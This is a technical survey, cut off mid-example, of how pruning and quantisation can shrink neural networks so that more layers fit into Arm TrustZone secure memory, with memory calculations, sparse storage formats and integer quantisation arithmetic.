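# Pruning and quantising neural networks to fit more layers into secure memory

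## Secure memory and what a network must store in it

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of computing steps called layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay fixed while the network runs. Phones, cameras and industrial sensors now run many networks themselves instead of sending data to a server. This avoids the delay of communicating with a server and keeps the user's data on the device, but also puts a copy of the network within reach of anyone who owns the device or breaks into it.

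A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose code and data the hardware isolates from the main operating system. A network that runs inside one stays hidden from an attacker who controls everything outside. But the isolated part often has only a few megabytes of memory, and on microcontrollers (small processors in sensors and appliances) only kilobytes, so most networks do not fit. Developers then run some layers inside and leave the rest exposed. Pruning, which removes weights, and quantisation, which stores each of the network's numbers in fewer bits, might let more layers fit. How much either can help depends on how large the protected memory is, what sets its size, and what a running network must keep there.

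### The two worlds of TrustZone

Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones and many embedded boards, introduced its trusted execution environment, TrustZone, in the early 2000s. *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization* (Mann, 2018) describes the core idea as a secure world and a normal world that the hardware keeps apart. The normal world runs Linux or Android and ordinary apps. The secure world runs its own small operating system, with trusted applications on top that traditionally handle data such as keys and fingerprints. Only the secure world can read or write secure memory.

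Both worlds take turns on the same processor cores. When an app needs a trusted application, software in the normal world executes an instruction called the Secure Monitor Call, and a small piece of privileged code switches the core to the secure world (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*). The app passes its data and receives the result through shared memory, a buffer that both worlds can read.

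The hardware checks the boundary between secure and non-secure memory at every access. Each request on the chip carries an extra address bit that marks it as secure or non-secure, and a filter in front of main memory, the TrustZone Address Space Controller, blocks non-secure requests for secure regions. The filter also checks requests from peripherals, so an attacker cannot simply use a network card to copy secure memory out.

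A protected network is stored encrypted on the device's ordinary storage. The normal world passes the encrypted weights through shared memory to the trusted application, which decrypts them with a key that only the secure world holds, runs the layers and returns the result. Most of the experiments on application processors use OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world.

Arm first built TrustZone for application processors, the Cortex-A chips in phones and small computers, and later adapted it for Cortex-M microcontrollers (Pinto and Santos, 2019, *Demystifying Arm TrustZone*). The microcontroller version, TrustZone-M, has the same purpose but works differently. These chips have no virtual memory, so programs use physical addresses directly. According to *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025), two units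 decide which addresses are secure. The manufacturer sets one permanently, and software in the secure world sets the other and can change it while the chip runs. Normal-world code enters the secure world only at designated entry points.

### The attacker and the two things to hide

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system for running part of a network inside TrustZone. It assumes an attacker with full access to the normal world, who could be the device's owner, a malicious app or a compromised operating system. Such an attacker can read every file and all of normal memory. Encrypting the model file does not help much on its own, because the processor needs the unencrypted weights while it computes. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running language models in TrustZone, cites an earlier study of mobile apps. Most of the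 apps left their models unprotected, and the others encrypted only the files, so an attacker could still copy the weights from memory.

The usual assumptions also exclude several kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the memory chips, side channels (which recover secrets from indirect signs such as timing) and attacks that only stop the service. Vandenberghe and colleagues exclude hardware faults induced by an attacker. Everyone has to assume that the secure-world software has no exploitable bugs.

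Within those assumptions, protection has two aims. One is to hide the model. Training can cost millions of dollars, and a competitor who copies the weights avoids that expense. The term "model stealing" covers both copying the weights and building a copy that performs about as well.

The other aim is to hide the model's training data. Networks tend to memorise details of their training examples, which helps an attacker try to tell whether a given record was in the training data. This attack is called membership inference. If a network was trained on one clinic's records, membership alone would reveal that a person had been a patient there. The attack is stronger when the attacker can observe the inside of the network as well as its answers, which is a reason to move layers into the secure world. Mo and colleagues started from the last layers, because these reveal the most about membership.

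Work on cloud servers mostly has a third aim, which is to keep users' inputs from the company that runs the machine. On a phone or a sensor, the inputs already belong to the person holding the device, and that person may be the attacker.

### Why secure memory is small

Part of the explanation is how the filter works. Wang and colleagues note that the address space controller can protect only eight contiguous stretches of physical memory, and that finding a large one on a running system is slow because other programs' data is scattered through memory. So device makers generally reserve a region at boot and leave it in place.

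The normal world permanently loses any memory reserved for the secure world, whether or not a trusted application is running. *Tessera* (2026), which proposes a different way to protect weights, gives the example of an 8 GB phone that reserves 2 GB, leaving 6 GB for everything else. The reserved region also has to be large enough for the biggest network the device will ever run, although a network uses only a small part of its weights at a time. Before on-device AI there was little reason to reserve so much memory. OP-TEE's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests 2 KB of stack and 32 KB of data for a typical trusted application.

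Designers also try to limit the amount of code in the trusted computing base, which is all the code and hardware that must be free of faults for the protection to hold. They keep it small so that people can check it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices*, count 192,114 lines in the trusted firmware and 242,849 in OP-TEE. TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning framework, has about 3.2 million lines, and Darknet, a light one, has 31,438. Xie, Wang and colleagues wrote their own library and got the part that must run in the secure world down to 3,365 lines.

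The concern is greater on microcontrollers. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *VECODI* that inference code shares the secure world with functions such as key storage and software updates, so a bug in the inference code could expose them.

The limited size of secure memory and the wish for a small trusted computing base restrict different things. Weights are data, so ten more megabytes of them add no code to audit. The wish for a small trusted computing base is therefore a reason to keep a large framework out of the secure world, but only a weak reason to keep out a large network. Weights stay out mostly because the reserved region is small.

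### Which limits come from the hardware

Published secure memory sizes for application processors mostly range from a few megabytes to a few tens of megabytes. Mo and colleagues used 16 MiB on the HiKey 960, a development board comparable to a phone, with 14 MiB for the trusted application and 2 MiB for the secure world's runtime. (A MiB is 1,048,576 bytes, which many sources write as MB.) The 16 MiB is 0.4% of the board's 4 GB. They also tried a Grapeboard, a small embedded board with 5 MiB of secure memory. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) gives 3–5 MB as the general limit and attributes this to high cost.

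As a statement about TrustZone that last figure is wrong, or at least out of date. On application processors the size is largely a build setting. OP-TEE's *Porting guidelines* tell developers to write it as a constant in a configuration file for each board, and the worked example reserves 32 MB, of which 4 MB go to OP-TEE itself and 28 MB to trusted applications. The secure bootloader then usually programs the address space controller to match. Several cases show how far the constant can move:

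- The firmware source that Arm publishes for the HiKey 960 sets aside 60 MB for OP-TEE by default, on the same board where the DarkneTZ experiments had 16 MiB.
- Apache Teaclave, a project for writing trusted applications in the Rust language, raised the space for them on an emulated board from 7 MB to 27 MB by editing constants in the emulator, the firmware and OP-TEE.
- Xie and colleagues tested secure memory of up to 500 MB on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, which has 1 GB in all and gave OP-TEE 16 MB beforehand.
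- On Kunpeng server processors an administrator can set up to 512 GB, according to Kunpeng's *Secure Memory Configuration*, which mentions 128 MB as a typical fixed size on end-user devices.

Setting the constant too low can stop a board from booting, though. An edit to OP-TEE accidentally cut the runtime's share on the HiKey boards from 2 MiB to the default 1 MiB, and a HiKey 960 crashed at boot until a developer, Forissier, restored the old value.

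A trusted application can also reach a software limit well before it fills secure memory. Vandenberghe and colleagues tried to run MobileNetV2, a compact image network, on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a board meant for AI work. The network takes 13.59 MiB, and the trusted application built around it came to 14.9 MiB. That was too large for OP-TEE's translation tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory. The network did run in the secure world as WebAssembly, a portable program format, because the WebAssembly runtime can take memory from outside the trusted application's allotment.

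In *DarkneTZ* the trusted application occupied 11,408 KiB (about 11.1 MiB) regardless of how many layers it held, because the runtime fixes the amount when it starts the application. The protected layers must therefore fit within the memory the trusted application is allowed to allocate, which can be several megabytes less than the size of secure memory.

Some limits on secure memory come from the hardware. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so a designer worried about someone probing the memory chips has reason to use only the RAM on the processor chip, and there is little of that RAM. The example board in the porting guidelines has 200 KB. STMicroelectronics explains that on its STM32MP15 chips, OP-TEE can get more on-chip secure memory only by taking over RAM meant for a second processor.

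The shortage of secure memory is clearest on microcontrollers. Kiri and colleagues put the secure RAM of these chips at tens of kilobytes, and Joia Neto and colleagues describe devices whose entire program and data memory is about that size. Software can move the boundary between the secure and non-secure worlds at run time, but such devices have almost no other memory to make secure.

On a Cortex-A board, developers can therefore change a constant to enlarge secure memory instead of compressing the network, which leaves less memory for the normal world, but they don't have this option on a Cortex-M chip.

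### What a running network keeps in memory

While a layer runs, memory must hold its weights, activations and scratch buffers. A network's weights are the largest part of the file that a developer ships. Activations are the intermediate values that layers compute for one input. Each layer reads the previous layer's activations and writes its own. Scratch buffers hold temporary copies needed only during the arithmetic.

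The relative size of weights and activations varies a lot between layers. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, so a layer with *n* inputs and *m* outputs has *n* × *m* weights (plus *m* constants, which are negligible), far more than its activations. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image, so it has few weights but produces a whole grid of values for each filter.

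A convolution with 64 filters of 3 × 3 points over a 56 × 56 grid with 64 channels is a normal size early in an image network. At 4 bytes per number, its weights take 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 × 4 = 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB. The input and output each take 56 × 56 × 64 × 4 bytes, about 0.77 MiB. Darknet and the library of Xie and colleagues first copy the input into one large matrix so that they can use a fast matrix-multiplication routine. This scratch buffer stores nine values for every input value, so it takes about 6.9 MiB, 49 times as much as the weights. Pruning every weight in the layer would free only 144 KiB.

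Whether a set of layers fits in a trusted application comes down to one inequality:

W + P + C ≤ M

W is the total size of the weights of the layers that run in secure memory. P is the peak, over those layers, of the activations and scratch data that must be held at once. C is the code, with its stack and other fixed data, and M is the space available to the trusted application. W is a sum because the weights must be ready for the next input. P is a maximum because layers run one after another and can reuse the same space, although an earlier layer's output must stay in memory until every later layer that reads it has run. A developer who loads the weights in pieces can bring W closer to a maximum too, but must then repeat the transfer for every input.

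On a microcontroller, the inequality usually becomes two, one for flash and one for RAM. Code and weights can stay in flash, which the processor reads in place, so only activations and scratch data have to fit in RAM.

Xie and colleagues use a similar formula that adds up the parameters, the intermediate results and the memory of the secure operating system. For three image networks it gives:

| Network | Size of the model | Secure memory needed |
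| --- | --- | --- |
| Darknet Reference | 28 MB | 93.59 MB |
| MobileNet | 17 MB | 133.1 MB |
| ResNet-18 | 44 MB | 144.5 MB |

MobileNet has the smallest file of the three but needs more memory than Darknet Reference. Its weights make up about an eighth of the total, so it would still need some 116 MB without them, far more than the 16 MB that OP-TEE offered. These totals are probably higher than necessary because they start from the memory that the library allocates in advance for every layer, whereas a leaner program would let layers share memory. But they show why file size is a poor guide to whether a model will fit.

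### The output layer that filled a 5 MiB region

In the discussion section of *DarkneTZ*, Mo and colleagues suggested pruning and quantisation as one way to fit more layers into TrustZone, but they did not test this. They found that a typical 16 MiB of secure memory could hold at least the last layer of practical image networks. The Grapeboard had only 5 MiB of secure memory, and the output layer of a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, with one neuron per class, took 4 MiB in floating-point arithmetic.

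The 4 MiB is nearly all weights, since the 1,000 outputs themselves take only 4,000 bytes. At 4 bytes per weight it works out to about 1,050 weights for each class, so it is reasonable to assume that the layer has 1,024 inputs, the nearest common width:

1,024 inputs × 1,000 classes × 4 bytes = 4,096,000 bytes ≈ 3.9 MiB

At 8 bits, each weight takes one byte, so the layer takes 1,024,000 bytes, just under 1 MiB. At 4 bits, two weights fit in one byte, so the layer takes 512,000 bytes, about 0.5 MiB. Going from 32 bits to 8 frees about 2.9 MiB, and going from 8 to 4 frees another 0.5 MiB.

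Whether that makes room for another layer depends on the layer. Shortly before the output, image networks often have a convolution with 1,024 filters of 3 × 3 points over 512 channels. It has 3 × 3 × 512 × 1,024 = 4,718,592 weights, more than four times as many as the output layer.

| Bits per weight | Output layer | Convolution before it | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 3.9 MiB | 18.0 MiB | 21.9 MiB |
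| 8 | 1.0 MiB | 4.5 MiB | 5.5 MiB |
| 4 | 0.5 MiB | 2.25 MiB | 2.7 MiB |

At 8 bits, the weights of the two layers alone still exceed 5 MiB, so the 2.9 MiB freed by quantising the output layer does not make room for the next one. At 4 bits the weights fit, but the layers also need memory for activations and code. On a grid of 7 × 7 points, with activations still in floating point, the convolution needs about 1.1 MiB for its input, output and scratch buffer, which brings the total to about 3.9 MiB and leaves 1.1 MiB for code. If the 5 MiB also has to hold the secure world's runtime, which takes 1 or 2 MiB on other boards, the second layer does not fit even at 4 bits.

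## Pruning, and when it frees memory

On the Grapeboard, even 4-bit weights left little or no room for a second layer. Pruning is the other way to shrink the weights, but whether it saves memory depends on which weights it removes and how the program stores the rest.

### Pruning as an optimisation problem

A network's loss is a number that measures its average error on a set of examples, and training lowers it by adjusting the weights. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, write pruning as the same problem with a limit on how many weights may differ from zero:

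minimise L(w) subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ κ

Here w is the list of all weights, L(w) is the loss, ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights, and κ is the number of weights the developer wants to keep. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. To remove whole filters or neurons, the developer limits the number of those instead.

Nobody can calculate exactly which weights are best to keep in a network of useful size, because there are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 weights out of 100, and networks have millions of weights. Practical methods score each weight by estimating how much the loss would rise without it, remove the weights with the lowest scores, and retrain the rest.

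In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Tran and colleagues set out the version of this loop that most later work builds on. They trained a network, removed every weight whose size fell below a threshold, and retrained the others from their existing values. The threshold for each layer was a multiple of the standard deviation of its weights. Retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for the missing ones. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, began to lose accuracy at about a third of its original weights without retraining, and at about a tenth with it. One round of pruning and retraining cut the number of weights fivefold without loss of accuracy, and several rounds cut it ninefold. Retraining took 173 hours, against 75 for the original training.

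Newer methods often remove weights gradually while training continues. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, raise the sparsity along a cubic curve:

sparsity at step t = final sparsity × (1 − (1 − t/T)³)

T is the number of steps over which weights are removed. With a final sparsity of 90%, about 79% of the weights are gone by the halfway point, so the network has a long time to adapt to the last, more damaging cuts. The tests used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). At 90% sparsity, the gradual schedule gave a perplexity of 11.60, compared with 14.11 when the same share of weights was removed in one step before retraining. The unpruned model scored 5.47.

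### Scores for weights and channels

The simplest score is the weight's magnitude, |w|. A small weight adds little to the sums a layer computes, and the score takes almost no computation. But magnitudes are hard to compare across layers, because a weight of 0.01 may be tiny in one layer and typical in another.

A more careful estimate starts from how the loss changes when a weight w becomes zero, which is roughly

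−g·w + ½·h·w²

where g is the gradient (the slope of the loss as that weight changes) and h is the curvature (how fast the slope itself changes). If g is close to zero and h is the same for every weight, this ranks weights exactly as magnitude does. Magnitude pruning is in effect a bet that those two assumptions are near enough to true.

*SNIP* scores each weight using the first term. It multiplies the weight by a mask value c, which is 1 if the weight is present and 0 if not, and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to c. By the chain rule this gradient equals w × g, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) also shows, and the score is its absolute value. If one weight is 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02, and another is 0.1 with a gradient of 0.3, their scores are 0.01 and 0.03. Pruning by mask gradient therefore removes the first weight, while pruning by magnitude removes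 the second. A single forward and backward pass gives all the mask gradients, whereas testing each removal separately would take one run over the data per weight.

SNIP applies this score before training starts. In a trained network the gradients are close to zero, so the first term carries little information, and Jang and colleagues use the second term instead. Calculating h exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so they substitute the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. They pruned OPT-125M, a small language model, to 90% sparsity by comparing weights across the whole network. Their score gave a perplexity of 43.84, and magnitude gave 54.79 because a single threshold removed nearly all the weights in the parts of the network where weights are smaller. Magnitude improved to 47.62 when every layer lost the same share.

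Pruning whole channels also requires a score for each one. *Deep Microcompression* (Busoye, Busoye and Eigbe, 2026) ranks each filter by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Network Slimming (2017) uses the scale factors of batch normalisation, a step that follows most convolutions in image networks. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then multiplies it by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant. Every channel has the same spread before the multiplication, so γ measures how much the channel varies when it reaches the next layer. Network Slimming penalises large γ values during training, which pushes many of them towards zero, and then removes the channels with the smallest γ. Language models mostly use other kinds of normalisation, so this score doesn't apply to them.

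### When removed weights free memory

Unstructured pruning removes the individual weights with the lowest scores, wherever they are in the network. Because it can remove any weight, it usually loses the least accuracy at a given sparsity. Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels or neurons, leaving an ordinary, smaller network.

In an ordinary array, a weight's position determines which input it is multiplied by. A removed weight therefore has to stay in the array as a zero, which takes as many bits as any other number. In *The Sparsity Tax*, Westerink, Sohail and colleagues (2026) stored a layer of 262,144 weights at 4 bits each, and the array took 128 KiB at every sparsity they tried. One of their processor designs used a bitmap, with one bit per weight, to skip the zeros. The design saved energy, but the bitmap added 32 KiB.

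To save memory the program must store only the weights it keeps, along with an index that records where each one belongs. Say a layer has N weights of b bits, the developer keeps a fraction k of them, and each index takes i bits. The ordinary array takes N × b bits and the sparse version takes k × N × (b + i). The sparse version is smaller only if

k < b / (b + i)

With 8-bit weights and 4-bit indices, the limit is 8/12, so pruning must remove more than a third of the weights before it saves memory. With 8-bit indices, the limit is 8/16, and pruning must remove more than half. If a developer removes 40% of the weights, the layer shrinks to 90% of its original size with 4-bit indices but grows to 120% with 8-bit indices.

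The formula leaves out the pointers that mark where each row begins, which are negligible in a large layer. It also assumes that the index is wide enough. Four bits can't number the 1,024 columns of a typical output layer, so short indices record the gap since the last kept weight. Macko and Boža (2025), in *MACKO*, describe such a format for graphics processors. A 4-bit gap covers at most 16 positions, and where the next kept weight is further away, the format stores an extra zero as padding. If the zeros fall at random, the fraction of weights that the format stores rises from k to

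k / (1 − (1 − k)^(2^i))

At moderate sparsity the padding hardly matters, but at high sparsity it determines which format is smaller. The table gives the size of a pruned layer as a share of its size when stored as an ordinary array of 8-bit weights.

| Weights kept | 4-bit gaps | 8-bit gaps | Bitmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 105% | 140% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% | 63% |
| 25% | 38% | 50% | 38% |
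| 10% | 18% | 20% | 23% |
| 5% | 13% | 10% | 18% |

The bitmap takes the least memory when most weights remain, because it uses one bit per position regardless of how many weights are kept. The 4-bit gaps are smallest when about 25% down to 8% of weights remain, and the 8-bit gaps are smallest below that.

Measurements roughly match the formula. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, pruned LLaMA-2-7B and stored it in the MACKO format with 16-bit weights and 4-bit gaps. They measured 65% of the original size at 50% sparsity, against a predicted 62.5%, and 13% at 95% sparsity, against a predicted 11% or so. Real zeros can be less evenly spread than random ones, which adds padding. In the layer that Westerink and colleagues tested, 4-bit weights with 4-bit gaps saved 68% at 95% sparsity, while zeros at random positions would have saved about 76%.

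Quantisation makes the indices larger relative to the weights. Han and colleagues used 5-bit indices for fully connected layers, which add 15.6% to the size of a 32-bit weight. The same index adds 62.5% to an 8-bit weight and more than doubles the size of a 4-bit one. With 4-bit weights and 4-bit indices, pruning must remove more than half the weights to save memory.

In some formats, the index width is chosen for speed. *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Sparse Convolution* (2026) packs a 16-bit weight and 16 bits of index into one 32-bit word so that a graphics processor can fetch both together. The format therefore takes less memory than an ordinary array of 16-bit weights only above 50% sparsity. Eight of the index bits give the input channel, so a layer can have at most 256 input channels, too few for the 512-channel convolution on the Grapeboard.

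A compromise called N:M pruning keeps exactly N weights in every group of M. Each index then only has to give a position within the group, and no padding is needed. In *Lightweight Software Kernels and Hardware Extensions for Efficient Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, Daghero, Jahier Pagliari and colleagues (2025) kept one 8-bit weight in four with a 2-bit index, which cuts the memory for a layer's weights by 69%, including the indices. They also tried keeping one weight in eight and one in sixteen on ResNet18, an image network, with a simulated microcontroller. They pruned only the network's 3 × 3 convolutions.

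| 3 × 3 weights kept | Memory | Accuracy | Processor cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 11.22 MB | 75.28% | 49.7 million |
| 1 in 4 | 3.66 MB | 75.78% | 68.4 million |
| 1 in 8 | 2.29 MB | 75.63% | 37.6 million |
| 1 in 16 | 1.26 MB | 73.79% | 21.5 million |

With only a quarter of its weights kept, the network took a third of the memory but ran 38% slower, because the processor spent more time looking up inputs than it saved on arithmetic. A sparse format also needs its own multiplication routines, which add to the trusted computing base in a trusted application. Structured pruning avoids both problems because the smaller network runs on the same code as the original.

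Han and colleagues kept 25% of the weights in AlexNet's output layer and 37% in its last convolution. As a rough estimate, pruning the two Grapeboard layers at those rates, with 8-bit weights and 4-bit gaps, would leave the output layer at about 0.4 MiB and the convolution before it at about 2.5 MiB. The total of 2.9 MiB is close to the 2.7 MiB that both layers take at 4 bits without pruning. The estimate may be optimistic. AlexNet's output layer has four times as many weights for the same 1,000 classes, so a larger share of them can probably be removed.

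### Activations

Removing individual weights does not reduce the memory needed for activations, because each output value is a sum of products, and a sum with fewer terms is still one number that the program has to store. The exception is a neuron that loses all its incoming or all its outgoing weights, which the developer can then delete. Han and colleagues found that retraining produces some neurons like this.

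Removing a channel shrinks the layer that produces it, the activations passed to the next layer, and the next layer itself. Suppose the first of two consecutive convolutions has 64 filters. Each filter produces one output channel, and every filter in the second layer has a set of weights for each of those 64 channels. Removing half the first layer's filters therefore halves the first layer's weights, the activations between the layers, and the second layer's weights. If every layer in a network loses half its channels, most layers keep only a quarter of their weights.

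This explains an odd result in *Efficient Network Inference via Hardware-Aware Architecture Search, Model Pruning & Quantization* (2026), where structured pruning at a rate of 10% removed far more than 10% of the weights. At a rate of 90%, a small image classifier kept only 18,582 of its 592,925 weights, about 3%. Its accuracy fell from 99.24% to 98.28% at a rate of 70%, and to 93.57% at 90%.

The difference between removing whole channels and removing single weights is largest in early layers, where activations and scratch data take up far more memory than weights. In the convolution on a 56 × 56 grid, for example, removing half of the 64 input channels and half of the 64 filters frees about 4.3 MiB, while removing single weights frees at most 144 KiB.

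Busoye and colleagues ran into this limit on the ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller with 32 KB of flash and 2 KB of RAM. The chip has no secure world, but the same memory calculation applies. They compressed the weights of LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, by a factor of 56, to 2.6 KB. The program still needed 5,880 bytes for activations, so it could not run. A second version kept 16 KB of weights but had far fewer channels in its early layers, which cut the activations to 1,296 bytes, so it ran. Its accuracy was 98.17%, compared with 98.77% for the first version and 99.42% for the original network.

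Removing channels lowers peak activation memory only at the layer that sets the peak. That is usually an early layer, and early layers are hard to prune. Han and colleagues found AlexNet's first convolution the most sensitive to pruning, probably because its input has only three colour channels. A developer who wants the whole network in secure memory still has to remove channels from the layer that sets the peak. A developer who protects only the last few layers, as in *DarkneTZ*, has little activation data to store, so removing single weights may be enough if the trusted application supports a sparse format.

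### Skip connections

Many networks limit which channels a developer can remove. In ResNets, a common family of image networks, each block of layers adds its input to its output, value by value, so the two must have the same number of channels in the same order. Removing a channel from one block's output therefore means removing the same channel from every other block linked to it by these additions, and a channel that is useless in one block may matter in the next.

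A common way round this is to prune only inside the blocks. *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning* (2026) prunes the first two convolutions in each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, 32 in total, and keeps all the channels that run between blocks.

This restriction severely limits how much memory pruning can save. In the first blocks of ResNet-50, the inner layers have 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid, and the connection around them has 256. At 4 bytes per value, the connection's values take 3.1 MiB and must stay in memory until the addition. While the block's last convolution runs, a simple program also holds its 0.8 MiB input and 3.1 MiB output, for a total of 6.9 MiB. Removing half of the inner channels reduces this total by 0.4 MiB.

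### How far pruning can go

Han and colleagues cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and VGG-16, another image network, from 138 million to 10.3 million without loss of accuracy. A single fully connected layer held 103 million of VGG-16's weights, and they removed 96% of them. These results are now mostly of historical interest because later image networks have no layer like that, so less can be removed without losing accuracy.

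The usual test is ResNet-50, which classifies photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes with about 76% accuracy. *Enhanced Structured Lasso Pruning with Class-wise Information* (2025) removed 55% of its weights by structured pruning and lost 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. *One-Cycle Structured Pruning via Stability-Driven Subnetwork Search* (2025) kept 75.49% accuracy with 43% of the original arithmetic. Neither figure measures peak memory, which may have fallen much less if the pruning stayed inside the blocks.

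Some results are worse. In *PruneX* (2025), the larger ResNet-152 lost more than a point of accuracy at 20% structured pruning and 4.6 points at 50% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Its unpruned accuracy was only 85.96%, well below what ResNets usually reach on that dataset, so the training may partly explain the losses.

ResNet-50 loses little accuracy at first under unstructured pruning. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) reports accuracy losses of 0.37, 1.30 and 1.98 percentage points at 50%, 60% and 70% sparsity after short retraining. Longer training can allow higher sparsity. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025), which compares methods from 2017 to 2020 with its own, lists accuracies of 73.6% to 75.5% at 90–92% sparsity, and 68% to 71% at 95%. Accuracy therefore seems to drop steeply somewhere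 past 90% sparsity.

Until recently, language models seemed to tolerate much less pruning. Popular methods such as SparseGPT removed weights in a single pass without retraining, and adjusted each layer to reproduce its old output. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) found that simple scores degrade rapidly beyond 60% sparsity, and Lee, Jang and colleagues describe a "sparsity wall" at 50–60%. They argued that the wall came from pruning each layer separately, and reached 90% by optimising the loss of the whole model. Jang and colleagues then did better with the gradual schedule and curvature score described above. Their perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B show how much of the old limit came from skipping retraining.

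| Sparsity | SparseGPT, no retraining | Magnitude, then retraining | Gradual pruning with curvature score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.72 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.18 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 20.52 | 13.48 |
| 99% | failed | 50.40 | 19.67 |

At 70% the choice of score hardly matters as long as the developer retrains. It matters a great deal at 99%.

Perplexity overstates how well these models perform, however. Jang and colleagues also pruned Qwen3-8B, another language model, and tested it on easy science questions. It answered 76% correctly at 70% sparsity and 51% at 95%. Arithmetic reasoning also got worse, especially at the highest sparsities. Their pruned models did only slightly better than small unpruned models with about as many weights. For a developer with a fixed amount of secure memory, training or downloading a small model may be nearly as good and needs no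 sparse format. The pruned LLaMA-2-7B still took 2.19 GB at 95% sparsity, far more than the secure memory of most devices.

Structured pruning of language models is harder. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) tested structured methods at pruning rates from 50% to 99% and found that most failed at high rates, some with infinite perplexity. Its own method could not prune the smaller models by 99%. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) removed only 5% to 35% of the neurons from models trained for maths or code. Accuracy fell gradually, but once pruning passed a certain point, the models often failed to stop writing, sometimes after giving the right answer.

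Smaller models also tolerate less pruning. *OBC-Prune* (2026) tested two reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, without retraining them. At 70% sparsity, the larger model was still about 46% accurate with the best method, and the smaller one about 6%. The networks that come closest to fitting in secure memory are much smaller than either.

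## Quantisation of weights and activations

Quantisation keeps every weight, so it doesn't need the indices that pruning does. Unlike pruning individual weights, it can also shrink activations and scratch buffers, but only if the program does its arithmetic at low precision too.

### From real values to integers

TensorFlow Lite, Google's framework for running networks on phones and smaller devices, uses a mapping that Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) set out in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*:

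r = S(q − Z)

Here r is the real value and q is the integer that the program stores in its place. The scale S is the gap between neighbouring values that the integers can represent. The zero-point Z is the integer that represents 0. The mapping has to represent 0 exactly because programs often pad the edges of an image with zeros. To quantise a value, software divides it by S, rounds to the nearest whole number, adds Z and clips the result to the range of the integer type.

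For five weights between −0.900 and 0.630, eight bits give 256 integers with 255 steps between them, so the scale S is 1.530 / 255 = 0.006 and the zero point Z is 0.900 / 0.006 = 150. Four bits give 15 steps, so S is 0.102 and Z rounds to 9.

| Weight | 8-bit integer | Value it stands for | 4-bit integer | Value it stands for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.900 | 0 | −0.900 | 0 | −0.918 |
| −0.347 | 92 | −0.348 | 6 | −0.306 |
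| 0.020 | 153 | 0.018 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.271 | 195 | 0.270 | 12 | 0.306 |
| 0.630 | 255 | 0.630 | 15 | 0.612 |

Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, which here is 0.003 at 8 bits and 0.051 at 4 bits. At 4 bits the smallest weight rounds to zero, and −0.347 and 0.271 round to the same magnitude.

One extreme weight makes the steps coarser for all the others. If the largest weight were 6.750 instead of 0.630, the 8-bit step would grow from 0.006 to 0.030. The developer can instead choose a narrower range and clip the extreme weight to its edge, which causes a large error in that weight but keeps the steps fine for the rest. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) compares the full range with the range that minimises the mean squared error. With 4-bit weights and one scale per layer, ResNet-18 reached 0.12% accuracy on ImageNet with the full range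 and 18.82% with the clipped range. The original network scores 69.68%, so clipping alone recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

### One layer in integer arithmetic

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. Replacing every real value with S(q − Z) moves the scales outside the sum, which then contains only integers:

q₃ = Z₃ + M × (Σ (q₁ − Z₁)(q₂ − Z₂) + b), where M = S₁S₂ / S₃

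The subscripts 1, 2 and 3 stand for the weights, the inputs and the output, and b is the integer bias. Suppose the inputs to the five weights above are 0.50, 1.20, 2.00, 0.80 and 1.50. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero-point of 0, the inputs become 25, 60, 100, 40 and 75. The layer then takes four steps.

1. **Multiply and add.** With the zero-point of 150 subtracted, the weights are −150, −58, 3, 45 and 105, and the products add up to 2,745. The program keeps the running total in a 32-bit accumulator. A product of two 8-bit numbers can need 16 bits, and a sum of 1,024 such products can need 26.
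2. **Add the bias.** The bias is a 32-bit integer with the scale S₁S₂, here 0.00012, so a bias of 0.12 becomes 1,000 and the total becomes 3,745.
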